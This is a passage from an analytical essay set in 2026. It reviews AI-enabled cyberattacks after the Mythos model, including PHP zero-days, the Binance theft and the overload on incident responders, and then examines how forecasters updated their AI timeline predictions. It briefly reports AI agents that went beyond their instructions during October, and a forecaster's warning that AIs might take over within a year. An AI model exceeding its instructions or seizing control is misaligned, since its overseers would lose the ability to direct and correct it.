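By 20 May, Reuters considered the early fears overstated (*Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated*, Insurance Journal, 2026). Security professionals told Reuters that a Mythos-level model would not immediately make new kinds of attack possible. One researcher with early access said that for months or years AI had been finding more bugs than people could handle, and that the hard part was checking and fixing them. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cybersecurity official, said most threats still didn't involve AI. But the researcher also said Mythos needed less skilful instructions than earlier models,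 and Nick Adam of the financial company State Street expected the remaining barriers to using such models to fall "pretty quickly".

That spring, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, called fears of autonomous AI attacks "understandable, but misplaced" in *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. It argued that AI was making existing methods faster and cheaper, and that defenders would have less time between the announcement of a flaw and the first attacks on it. It cited the security company CrowdStrike's judgement that moderately skilled groups, including North Korea's, would gain the most. It also warned that defenders who worried about hypothetical AI-powered zero-days might be preparing for the wrong threat. CSIS qualified much of this with "for now", and noted that Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public.

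### Flaws found and flaws attacked

The number of known flaws kept rising after the spring increase that Mythos's early users helped cause. On 30 September Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit flaws, and which types they find. Lambert calls the rise in published vulnerabilities exponential and expects it to take a long time to level off. As with Firefox, a higher count partly reflects more searching. Many of the searchers want the flaws repaired, so a record month can leave software safer once users install the fixes.

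In October, so many critical flaws came to light that people in the security industry began to call the month "Black October". The most alarming were in PHP, the programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. Researchers using AI found long-hidden vulnerabilities in it, and European governments took websites offline on 21 October as a precaution against attack, according to Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026).

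*Black October and Cybersecurity's Urgency Problem*, a post on the security blog Between The Hacks, reports that Amazon's decoy systems recorded attempts to use the PHP flaws from 17 October, four days before the public announcement. Somebody had therefore found the flaws independently or learned of them early, and it isn't known whether AI was involved. In a later campaign, an attacker combined the PHP flaws with a weakness in Linux and took over 24 firewalls and a management server. Three of these systems were associated with a US government-linked environment.

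Only some of the October alarms led to attacks. Attackers exploited a flaw in Brotli, a compression component built into many programs, and the American cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 27 October. When Broadcom announced the flaws in its VMware software, it knew of no attacks using them. Between The Hacks objects to counting every website that uses PHP as a potential victim, because many have installed the fix or don't meet the conditions for an attack.

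CSIS was right that defenders would have less time. But its advice about zero-days became outdated, since the PHP flaws were zero-days that researchers had found with AI. Google had already announced on 11 May that a major criminal group had used AI to discover an unknown flaw and was planning to exploit it on a large scale. Google thought it might have prevented the attack by finding the flaw in time, according to HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors*.

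### The strain on incident responders

Companies that suspect a break-in usually hire incident responders, specialists who work out what happened and remove the intruder. Reuters asked 16 cybersecurity, technology and insurance firms about October, and Claims Journal published the results.

| Firm | October 2026 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | Five times as many calls from regular customers for response teams | Not stated |
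| Sygnia | Three times as many attacks | October 2025 |
| Cisco | More than twice as many incidents | 2026 average |
| Kroll | Up 72% | October 2025 |
| LevelBlue | Up 60% | October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Up 41%, but severe incidents level | October 2025 |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Up 27% | October 2025 |
| Sophos | Flat, but billable hours up 23% | October 2025 |
| Huntress | Flat | October 2025 |

On 29 October, Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had from January to June. Its chief executive, Guy Segal, told Reuters that an American company had agreed to pay a ransom, but the criminals replied that they were too busy and would return when they had capacity.

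These firms sell help with break-ins, so they benefit when people think attacks are surging. Their figures also measure different things, and not every call for help involves a break-in. *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026) reports that a team at the security firm Armadin spent days sorting through hundreds of supposed exploits, many of which didn't work, while also answering customers who wanted to know whether they were exposed. Some of October's extra work therefore came from alarm about the flaws, and some had little to do with AI, because ransomware gangs had already returned from their usual summer lull.

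Even so, most of the firms reported a large increase, and they probably didn't all invent one. Rapid7's result may be the most informative. It saw total incidents rise while severe ones stayed level, which is what we would expect if AI mainly lets criminals attempt more low-effort attacks. But Rapid7 is only one firm, and it described its increase as part of a year-long climb.

### Confirmed losses and AI's part in them

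The largest confirmed loss of the period came on 29 October, when hackers stole $6.34 billion from Binance, the world's biggest cryptocurrency exchange. Binance and other platforms froze about $2.85 billion of it but could not freeze the remaining $3.5 billion or so (Greig, 2026, *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft*). Binance said it had replaced 98% of the affected assets, so the company seems to have absorbed most of the loss (Slashdot, 2026, *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool*). The FBI and other American agencies blamed North Korea, which denied responsibility.

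The theft is weak evidence that those who warned about AI were right. Security experts believe the hackers may have used AI to research targets and deceive employees, but nobody has confirmed this (Constantin, 2026, *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*). In Binance's own account, AI was used as bait and was also a target. In June an engineer downloaded malicious software while installing a popular AI coding tool, and the attackers later compromised some of the company's internal AI tools. The decisive step was a fake job interview in September, in which the attackers persuaded another engineer to download an infected assignment. Greig says the tactics resembled dozens of North Korean attacks over the previous five years.

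But the amount stolen was unprecedented. One blockchain analyst said North Korea had stolen roughly as much in one evening as in the previous six years. If AI did help, the case fits the CSIS view that AI would strengthen moderately skilled groups using familiar methods. It would also show that a familiar method can cause enormous damage, so the view that AI only makes attacks faster and cheaper is less reassuring than it sounds.

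A smaller case has more direct evidence of AI use. The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026) describes an attacker who used Claude Code while breaking into 429 website administration panels and taking records from four organisations. Global Rift's *"Black October" Shows How AI Is Changing the Economics of Hacking* (2026) reports that in early December the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, confirmed "some data compromise" on federal networks from an intrusion that apparently involved AI tools.

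| Case | Confirmed damage | Evidence that the attackers used AI |
|---|---|---|
| Binance | $6.34 billion stolen | Outside experts' belief |
| PHP campaign | 24 firewalls and a server compromised | None established; AI helped researchers find the flaws |
| Ukrainian organisations | More than 628,000 records taken | Reported use of Claude Code |
| Canadian federal networks | "Some data compromise" | Apparent use of AI tools |

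*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) collects published reports of attacks in which AI use is stated or credibly suspected. It lists 289 since January 2023, including 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. It grades AI use as confirmed in 146, because someone such as the victim, a government or the AI's maker says AI was used and has evidence. In another 110, AI use is inferred from traces such as AI-written code, and in 33 it is only suspected.

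These totals depend on what people notice and publish, and interest in AI attacks has grown enormously. That growth is a little less likely to explain the tracker's figures on how much the AI did. AI carried out attack work itself, alone or under partial supervision, in 13 of 80 cases (16%) in 2025 and 79 of 177 (45%) in 2026. Journalists may prefer the more dramatic cases, and only 57 of the 289 cases have coverage from at least two independent publishers. Still, the increase is consistent with criminals getting more capable agents. *'The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane'* (Lake, 2026) also includes AI agents that went beyond their instructions among October's incidents, but those are a separate problem from criminals using AI.

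None of these cases comes close to the crippled national infrastructure that Friedman had feared in April.

### Lambert's reassessment

Lambert writes the newsletter Interconnects and generally defends open-weight models. A few weeks before Black October, he argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model in April. He thought such a leak would have been bad for society and clearly increased incidents, but that it would have sped up existing trends without creating a new level of risk.

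His main evidence was GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model that he believed could hack as well as Mythos. It had been available for over a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He wrote that people who warned about open models were in effect predicting unprecedented harm from crippled infrastructure, and that they were "set up to be wrong".

After the October disclosures, many readers challenged him. On 30 October he replied that he largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it, and that he was not a cybersecurity expert. He conceded that he should have said what "fine" meant, and was no longer sure the word fit an expensive, forced change in how the software industry works. He thought it suited readers who already expected a difficult period but understated the problem to everyone else. He also said he should have given more credit to members of the AI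 safety community who had described a new era of instability in reasonable terms.

He still distinguished between technology companies working extra hard to protect people and public infrastructure going down, and he still thought Wiblin and Anthropic had exaggerated. Mowshowitz's prediction of chaos seemed more reasonable to him, though so far the chaos had affected only those running large digital products. He saw the strain on incident responders as a sign that the system was working. He warned against reading much into the Binance theft, which had only just become public, because the cryptocurrency industry has a long history of hacks.

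He also stressed that a flaw is only one step towards harm. Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. A criminal with the same exploit would still have to get people to visit the site. He said his underlying view was closer to the idea that open models help balance attack and defence.

Lambert deserves credit for quoting his own claim in full and reconsidering it within weeks. His distinction between strain and collapse has held up so far. He is less convincing in his reply to critics who told him that the AI safety community had never predicted a true disaster. He answered that what matters is how people hear a message. That may be a fair complaint about communication, but forecasters should be scored on what they predicted, and Anthropic wrote only that the consequences "could" be severe. His view of the responders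 also looks too generous now that Sygnia and others have described turning victims away.

A bigger problem is that we can't infer from GLM-5.3 what a leak in April would have done. By the time GLM-5.3 appeared, defenders had spent months repairing software with the help of Mythos and other models. After an April leak, attackers would have started at the same time as defenders. Lambert himself, in an earlier Interconnects post, *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, called it "a total blessing" that open models take six to 18 months to reproduce a closed model's abilities, which suggests that losing that delay would have been harmful.

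### When an absence of damage counts as evidence

Reuters called the fears overstated after about a month, and Lambert reached his first conclusion after little more than a month with GLM-5.3. Both drew on the absence of a catastrophe. How strongly this counts against the warnings depends on how likely a catastrophe was by then if they were correct.

In May, attackers were very unlikely to have a model as capable as Mythos, because Anthropic was still restricting access and they would have needed to steal it or find something as good. That changed over the summer. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued on 26 June that open-weight models had closed the gap, so keeping the best closed models away from criminals no longer offered much protection. Lambert's choice of GLM-5.3 puts the change somewhat later.

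Defenders can also prevent the damage that a warning describes, as Google may have done in May. If a company repairs a flaw that Mythos found, the lack of a later attack doesn't show that the flaw was harmless.

Attacks take time to plan, and victims often learn of them late. The campaign against Binance began in June, but the theft came at the end of October. A count of disasters made in August would have included nothing for Binance, although attackers were already collecting information about its engineers.

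Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a Mythos-level model would cause a disaster if attackers had it. While access is restricted, she might expect a given month to pass without a disaster with 95% probability if the danger is real and 99% if it isn't. Six such months should then lower her estimate only to 44%. Once anyone can download an equivalent model, a month without a disaster might be only 60% likely if the danger is real, and still 99% likely if it isn't. One such month would lower her estimate from 50% to 38%, and six would lower it to about 5%.

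The numbers are invented. The calculation also makes six months look more informative than they are, because it treats each month as independent even though good repairs in one month protect people in the next. But the example shows why Lambert's month justified only a modest change of mind.

A lack of damage is strong evidence against a warning when attackers have had the capability long enough to use it, defenders no longer have a large head start, and investigators have had time to find hidden break-ins. It also has to be clear how much damage the warning predicted. October's thefts and overloaded responders are evidence against a prediction that little would change, but they can't confirm or refute a prediction of "an actual disaster" until someone defines the term.

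Some defenders told Axios in October that they expected the struggle to last another 12 to 18 months. If freely available models at Mythos's level have caused no lasting failure of essential services by spring 2028, it will be very hard to argue that such a model would have been disastrous in attackers' hands by then. It will still be unclear whether it would have been disastrous in April 2026, when the world was unprepared.

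## How far a commentator should change position after a large jump

Lambert kept most of his view after Black October, while other commentators have changed theirs almost completely after a single announcement. Surprise is a poor guide to how far to move. By Bayes' theorem, the size of a revision should depend on how much more likely the event was on one view than on the other. If it was 15 times as likely on the first view, it multiplies the odds in favour of that view by 15. The odds stay the same if both views made the event equally likely, however dramatic it was.

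### Working the rule through Todd's 7%

After OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution, Todd called the 7% chance he had given AI of solving a famous open problem by the end of 2027 "woefully off". He had thought there might be a wide gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new insights.

Suppose, for illustration, that his 7% was a compromise between a fast view, which gave the event a 30% chance, and a slow view, which gave it 2%. If *w* is his belief in the fast view, then

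0.30*w* + 0.02(1 − *w*) = 0.07

and *w* is about 18%. After the event, his belief in the fast view should equal the share of the original 7% that came from it, which is 0.30 × 0.18 / 0.07, or about 77%.

His next forecast should move much less than that. If the two views again imply chances of 30% and 2% for a comparable feat, he should now put its chance at about 23%. That is more than three times his old figure, but he should still think the feat unlikely, because even the fast view implies only a 30% chance.

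The answer depends heavily on how much chance the slow view allowed.

| Chance on the fast view | Chance on the slow view | Belief in the fast view before | Belief in the fast view after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2% | 18% | 77% |
| 60% | 2% | 9% | 74% |
| 30% | 1% | 21% | 89% |
| 30% | 5% | 8% | 34% |

Doubling the probability of the jump under the fast view changes the result little, because a forecaster whose overall estimate was still 7% must have believed that view less to begin with. Raising the probability under the slow view from 1% to 5% changes the result a great deal. A sceptic who gave the jump a 5% chance therefore needs to revise much less than one who gave it 1%. After the event, it is tempting for a sceptic who said 1% to remember having said 5%.

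Forecasters who expect fast progress have to apply the same arithmetic to their misses. *2025 in AI predictions* records that Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, but none did. If the fast view implied a 60% chance and the slow view 1%, someone who gave the fast view an 18% chance of being right at the start of the year should have lowered that to about 8% by the end. Anyone who didn't make that revision in December can't fairly claim the full upward revision the following September.

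### Three people who changed their minds

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40. The best model at the time managed about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by year-end, and she raised her forecast above that in case the faster recent trend continued. In February, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. By 5 March, Cotra, who now works at METR, thought her forecast was much too low and expected more than 100 hours.

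The measurement alone was too imprecise to justify so large a change. A horizon that doubles every four months would grow about 5.7-fold in the remaining ten months. From 12 hours it would reach 68, but from 5.3 hours, the bottom of the confidence interval, it would reach only 30, not far from Cotra's original forecast. She said she didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, and she had other evidence. METR's set included 19 software tasks that it estimated would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Elsewhere, agents had built a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. Her new forecast still requires the horizon to double about every three and a quarter months. It may also be impossible to score, because she doubts that METR can write tasks long enough to measure such a horizon.

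In March 2025, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, bet the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu that AI would not, by 2030, autonomously produce number theory papers as good as those published in 2025 by the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. Litt, who would be the judge, risked $750 to win $250, which makes sense only for someone who puts AI's chance of success below 25%. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, he conceded in August 2026, days after OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems. No AI had yet met the terms, but he expected one to do so very soon.

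Litt also explained which of his reasons had failed. In 2025 he knew that the models had read everything, but he thought they lacked other abilities that a human with so much knowledge would use to do very good mathematics. Some of those abilities were easier to add than he expected, and others were unnecessary because the models had superhuman strengths that made up for lacking them. He had also assumed that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, which he now thinks is definitely false. He thinks the models' best work still covers only a small part of what mathematicians do. He gave up the bet entirely, but he changed his view of what the models can do only where the evidence contradicted it.

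Rob Wiblin revised his view in the opposite direction. In an April video for 80,000 Hours, he described Mythos Preview as "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth". In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he wished he hadn't said it. He had reasoned that Mythos could find serious unknown flaws in every major browser and operating system, that top government hacking groups can do the same, and that these groups can get into any ordinary device. But a hacker usually has to combine several flaws to break in, and Anthropic had not shown that Mythos could do this against fully updated Windows, Mac and Linux machines. Only the best state-level hackers have ever broken into iPhones remotely.

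He kept his broader view that AI had become hugely important for computer security, and gave even odds that people had overstated Mythos's abilities. He also pointed out that Anthropic had published digital fingerprints of flaws it hadn't yet disclosed, so outsiders could eventually check that it had them.

One of Wiblin's arguments needs more care. He wrote that if OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos, this was if anything more worrying, because it meant the abilities were spreading faster. Under Bayes' theorem, the two possible answers to a question can't both raise the same estimate. If learning that Mythos was far ahead would make a reader more worried, learning that it wasn't should make her less worried. Wiblin can reply that two estimates are involved. News that GPT-5.5 had caught up should lower her estimate of Mythos's lead and bring forward the date by which she expects attackers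 to have a similar model. Whether she ends up more worried overall depends on which matters more to her.

### The panel's small revision

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel changed position much less than any of these three. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, panellists rated how important AI would be by 2040, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first rating, and 11% lowered their rating by more than one level.

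A small revision may have been reasonable. Someone who thinks laws and institutions will determine how much AI matters in 2040 would have expected much the same impact whether the models of early 2026 were good or very good.

That defence doesn't work for the panel's forecasts about software. The median expert gave an even chance that by 2030 an AI would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. From the survey's baseline of an hour and a half, reaching eight hours would take about 2.4 doublings. Even at the old rate of one every seven months, that would happen in September 2027. The experts' answers also fit together badly. Getting from the 3.4 hours they expected at the end of 2026 to eight hours only in 2030 would mean that the doubling time had lengthened to well over two years. (The two medians may come from different people, but the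 mismatch is large.)

The panel also gave dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as a commercial system that does at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a 90th-percentile professional, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Because the experts' date depends on that assumption, it implies only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, half of the 80%. Their other answers suggest that the chance reaches 50% around 2057.

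All these answers predate the mathematical results of the autumn and METR's report on Anthropic.

### Out to 2032 and back

The *AI 2027* team has revised its dates in public more often than almost anyone.

| When | Position |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 is the most likely year for AGI, with medians somewhat later |
| December 2025 | A new model puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did |
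| January 2026 | Median for an "automated coder": late 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2032 (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | The same milestone: mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier again |
| November 2026 | A "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 |

An automated coder is an AI so good that the company using it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher would have to meet the same standard for AI research, which is harder, so the change in the last row is even larger than it looks.

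Some of this movement was a response to events. According to FutureSearch, Kokotajlo said he had moved to later dates partly because progress in 2025 was slightly slower than he expected. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then gave several reasons for returning to earlier dates. They had thought METR's time horizon was doubling every five and a half months, and now put the doubling time at four months (Kokotajlo) or four and a half (Lifland). Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Opus 4.6 that he cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years of human work to one. The forecaster at FutureSearch, who had been more cautious all along, moved only from 2032 to 2031 that month.

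A good forecasting record contains revisions in both directions, because forecasters who can tell which way their next revision will go should already have made it. A forecaster who has to move dates earlier every few months is probably making each revision too small. Lifland's dates moved later and then earlier, as one would hope from someone responding to mixed evidence.

Later events have given less support to the December 2025 change. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gave later dates largely because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. Eleven months later, the size of that speed-up was what surprised the team most. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its historical rate. In August,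 even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The update lists possible explanations for the model's failure but reaches no firm conclusion.

### What METR's report was evidence for

In August Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. After METR's report in November, everyone on the team thought one would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI could do all white-collar work by the end of that year. Christiano, who had lost the Olympiad bet, said that AIs might take over within six to 12 months. Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, on the military news site Defense One, that some experts said superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the next year. They deserve credit for admitting an error, but "might" could mean a 5% chance or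 a 60% one.

A report that something has happened is weaker evidence than the thing itself. Suppose a forecaster gives a 4% chance that AI is already speeding up research this much, and that an inquiry like METR's would find such a speed-up 80% of the time if it was real and 15% of the time if it wasn't, perhaps because employees overestimate how much AI helps them. The report should then raise her estimate to about 18%. The AI Futures Project's main calculation instead keeps only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate, which in effect assumes the estimate is right. That gives a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. The team also used simpler extrapolations, most of which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, and its overall forecast allows for them.

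Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but had second thoughts within weeks. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that the report is evidence only about AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time usually think the slow part comes later, when an AI that is superb at AI research has to learn about everything else. METR didn't study that stage, so its findings were about as likely whether these people are right or wrong, and shouldn't change their minds.

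He also suspects that Anthropic's researchers had much more computing power for experiments. According to one model, doubling the usual growth in that computing power would make progress 1.24 times as fast, without any extra help from AI.

Tadepalli's last argument about the size of the speed-up is weaker. In informal polls, Anthropic staff had said that AI let them work up to 12 times as fast. He had earlier used a figure of seven, then realised it implied that Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than lose its AI models. He calculates a figure of only about 1.3 from OpenAI's survey of its own researchers. But OpenAI asked them to compare current AI with GPT-5.2, an older model, so the 1.3 excludes any speed-up GPT-5.2 already provided. A survey of OpenAI's researchers is also weak evidence about Anthropic.

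In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thought many people were making up for earlier failures to revise their views, and asked what they had expected to find in a METR report from inside Anthropic. Someone who had believed the companies' own accounts would have predicted most of it, and so had little reason to change position in November. He also worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the normal expectation.

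80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes a similar earlier cycle. After the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024, many people expected AGI soon. They grew sceptical during 2025, and in early 2026 began predicting an imminent explosion of progress. The article argues that AI became "gradually but relentlessly" more useful each month throughout. If so, much of the change in opinion didn't reflect a change in the rate of progress.

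### The Riemann hypothesis

In July, forecasters on Metaculus expected the Riemann hypothesis to be resolved in the 2040s. Just before Alpöge announced his proof, their estimate was around 2035. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, cautions that many forecasters there don't keep their forecasts up to date, so they probably expected it somewhat earlier, though nowhere near 2026.

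On 6 October OpenAI announced 722 manuscripts, each solving a well-known open problem, and one of them concerned the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a relative of the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström (2026) says in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that the November proof was a huge surprise even after this strong hint.

Claude did worse than the human forecasters. When the forecaster Peter Wildeford asked it for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05% and warned that anything above 0.5% would be badly miscalibrated. A median of 2035, spread evenly over the years, implies nearly 1% for any 40 days. The log score for 0.05% is −7.6, twice as bad as the superforecasters' score on Olympiad gold. Claude's largest error was failing to treat the question itself as evidence, since people are more likely to ask about a proof when one may have just appeared.

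Within days, traders may have made the opposite mistake. P versus NP asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. The market price for someone settling it before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% in about a week, which multiplied the odds by at least 19. The Riemann proof alone would justify that only if it were at least 19 times as likely in a world where P versus NP is settled before 2028 as in one where it isn't. But there was other news that week. Kai Williams reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had also announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Mowshowitz calls the jump an overreaction, although he thinks 5% had been too low and has no strong opinion about the new price. He is surer that traders were wrong to give a 16% chance of a verified answer within 37 days.

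In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that people were misreading it. He wrote that a gifted mathematician had steered the work for months and that, as far as he could tell, current AI could not have done it alone. The mathematician and Claude had also relied on Lean and its library mathlib, which contains more than two million lines of mathematics that people had spent years writing. Medicine and business have nothing like that. Marcus compared the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which amazed people but led to little outside chess.

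To judge whether such a reading is a fair refinement or a moved standard, readers can ask whether the commentator stated the condition beforehand. Marcus passes this test on checkability, because he points to a 2024 post in which he predicted that methods relying on verification would help mathematics more than other fields. On that view, he should expect the success in mathematics, and it gives him little reason to expect the same in biology. His earlier prediction does not excuse his dismissal of Schmidt's forecast.

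Litt could more easily than Marcus defend his forecast by saying that a human steered the AI. When he agreed his bet in 2025, Litt wrote that AI would quite likely be involved in an *Annals*-level paper by 2030 but was quite unlikely to produce one on its own. If he had pointed to Alpöge's role in November, he would have been applying a rule he had already published. In his article, Marcus cites no earlier statement that a proof by a mathematician and an AI together wouldn't count. The expert panel's Millennium question counted substantial help from AI, so panellists who gave low forecasts can't use this defence.

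Alpöge's account also gives Marcus only partial support. Alpöge says he guided the work to the right starting point, by analogy with a simpler problem where he was combining two quite different ideas. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and he credits Claude with a step that he expects to astonish other mathematicians. He works for the company that makes Claude, so his account calls for some caution. Still, the letter is evidence that a human helped, and doesn't show that the proof needed one.

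Marcus also objected that the proof runs to 250,000 pages and has so far yielded no new techniques that he has heard of. This looks more like a change of standard. The Riemann hypothesis has been famous since the 19th century because nobody could prove it, and few people had said before that an ugly proof would be disappointing evidence about AI. Alpöge describes some of the ideas as new and expects other people to shorten the proof drastically.

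Enthusiasts can move standards too. The mathematician Kit Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks people will remember the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in perhaps the hardest kind of thinking. A joint proof can't establish that by itself. Yudkowsky has a better claim to some credit, because he says that people had named this problem more often than any other as an advance warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. To get full credit, those people would also need to have said what it was a warning of, and how soon.

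Commentators have to drop even a condition they stated in advance once AI meets it. After the 2025 Olympiad, it was fair to point out that no AI had solved the hardest problem. In July 2026, according to *hurtling through 2026*, several systems scored a perfect 42. Anyone who had relied on that unsolved problem should have changed position then.

Yudkowsky and Marcus still disagree about how widely the methods will work. Yudkowsky expects them to make AI very good at anything that people can definitely test, including building better AI. Marcus thinks they depend on resources that only mathematics has. To make their views checkable, Marcus could name a result in biology or robotics that he doesn't expect AI to reach by the end of 2028, and Yudkowsky could name one that he does.

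## How a track record should change whom to trust

Few readers can judge for themselves whether Yudkowsky or Marcus is right about how far AI's success in mathematics will spread. Past forecasts can help the rest decide how much weight to give each person's opinion. By Bayes' theorem, if one forecaster gave the actual outcome three times as much probability as another, the odds that the first understands the subject better should triple.

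### How much four good forecasts are worth

Domain experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters did to all four AI results in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. The last column shows the running product of the ratios.

| Test | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 | 8.0 |
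| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 | 17 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 | 65 |

On this calculation, the results favour the experts by about 65 to 1, so a reader who had trusted the two groups equally should now be more than 98% sure that the experts were the better guide to AI.

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the questions were independent, and they weren't. If both groups had been told in 2022 that a language model would reach the MATH score, a superforecaster who had given the MMLU result 7.2% would have realised that these models were improving much faster than she had thought, and might have raised her forecast to 60%. An expert might have gone from 25% to 70%. The ratio on MMLU would then have been about 1.2 instead of 3.5, because most of the disagreement was about how fast language models would improve, and the MATH result would already have settled that.

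At the opposite extreme, all four results reflect one fact, that language models improved quickly, and a reader should count it only once. The typical ratio in the table (the geometric mean) is 2.8, which gives odds of about 3 to 1, so the reader who started with equal trust should be about 75% sure of the experts.

For the cases in between, a rough statistical rule is that *n* results with an average correlation of *r* carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent results.

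| Average correlation | Equivalent number of independent results | Odds in favour of the experts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 65 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 14 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 5 to 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 3.4 to 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.8 to 1 |

Nobody can measure the correlation from one tournament, but it was probably high. The first three tests were run on the same general-purpose language models, and the models that won Olympiad gold were developed from them. The correlation wasn't perfect, because a model can answer questions about a long passage without being able to write a proof, and the Olympiad result also depended on the new training methods behind reasoning models. A correlation between 0.5 and 0.8 puts the odds between about 3 to 1 and 5 to 1.

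A forecaster can also get several linked questions right through one lucky assumption. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of someone in 2023 forecasting American politics in 2025. Her overall score will probably be mediocre if she treats the presidential election as a coin flip, but she has an even chance of an excellent score if she picks a winner and bases every other forecast on that guess. Someone who assumed in 2022 that AI would improve quickly at everything made a similar bet. Five more correct forecasts from the same boom would add little evidence of that person's skill, while correctly predicting a slowdown would add a lot.

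The weights matter less than one might expect when a reader combines two forecasts. Experts gave a 9% chance that Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave 1%. The simple average is 5%. Weighting the experts 3 to 1 raises it to 7%, and weighting them 65 to 1 raises it to 8.9%. Because the answer depends partly on Bostrom's judgement, a good record on benchmarks is only partly relevant, and a forecast between 5% and 7% seems reasonable.

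### Different questions, different guides

The experts' lead did not extend to forecasts of the trial that tested whether chatbots help novices in a biology laboratory. Superforecasters came closest to the result, and virologists were furthest off. When Parry and colleagues resampled the forecasts to check whether that order was due to chance, it held in more than 75% of the samples, so it is probably real but far from certain.

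The two cases called for different knowledge. To forecast a benchmark, it helps to know how quickly models are improving and what researchers plan to try next. The laboratory result depended more on how often beginners fail at delicate work. Generalists who start by assuming that most people fail at hard new tasks have an advantage on such questions.

Superforecasters are themselves experts in forecasting. In a survey published in February 2026, the institute asked when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on its ForecastBench test. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. By July several AI systems had roughly matched that score. The superforecasters' earlier date looks best so far, though we won't know until an AI system clearly beats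 the score.

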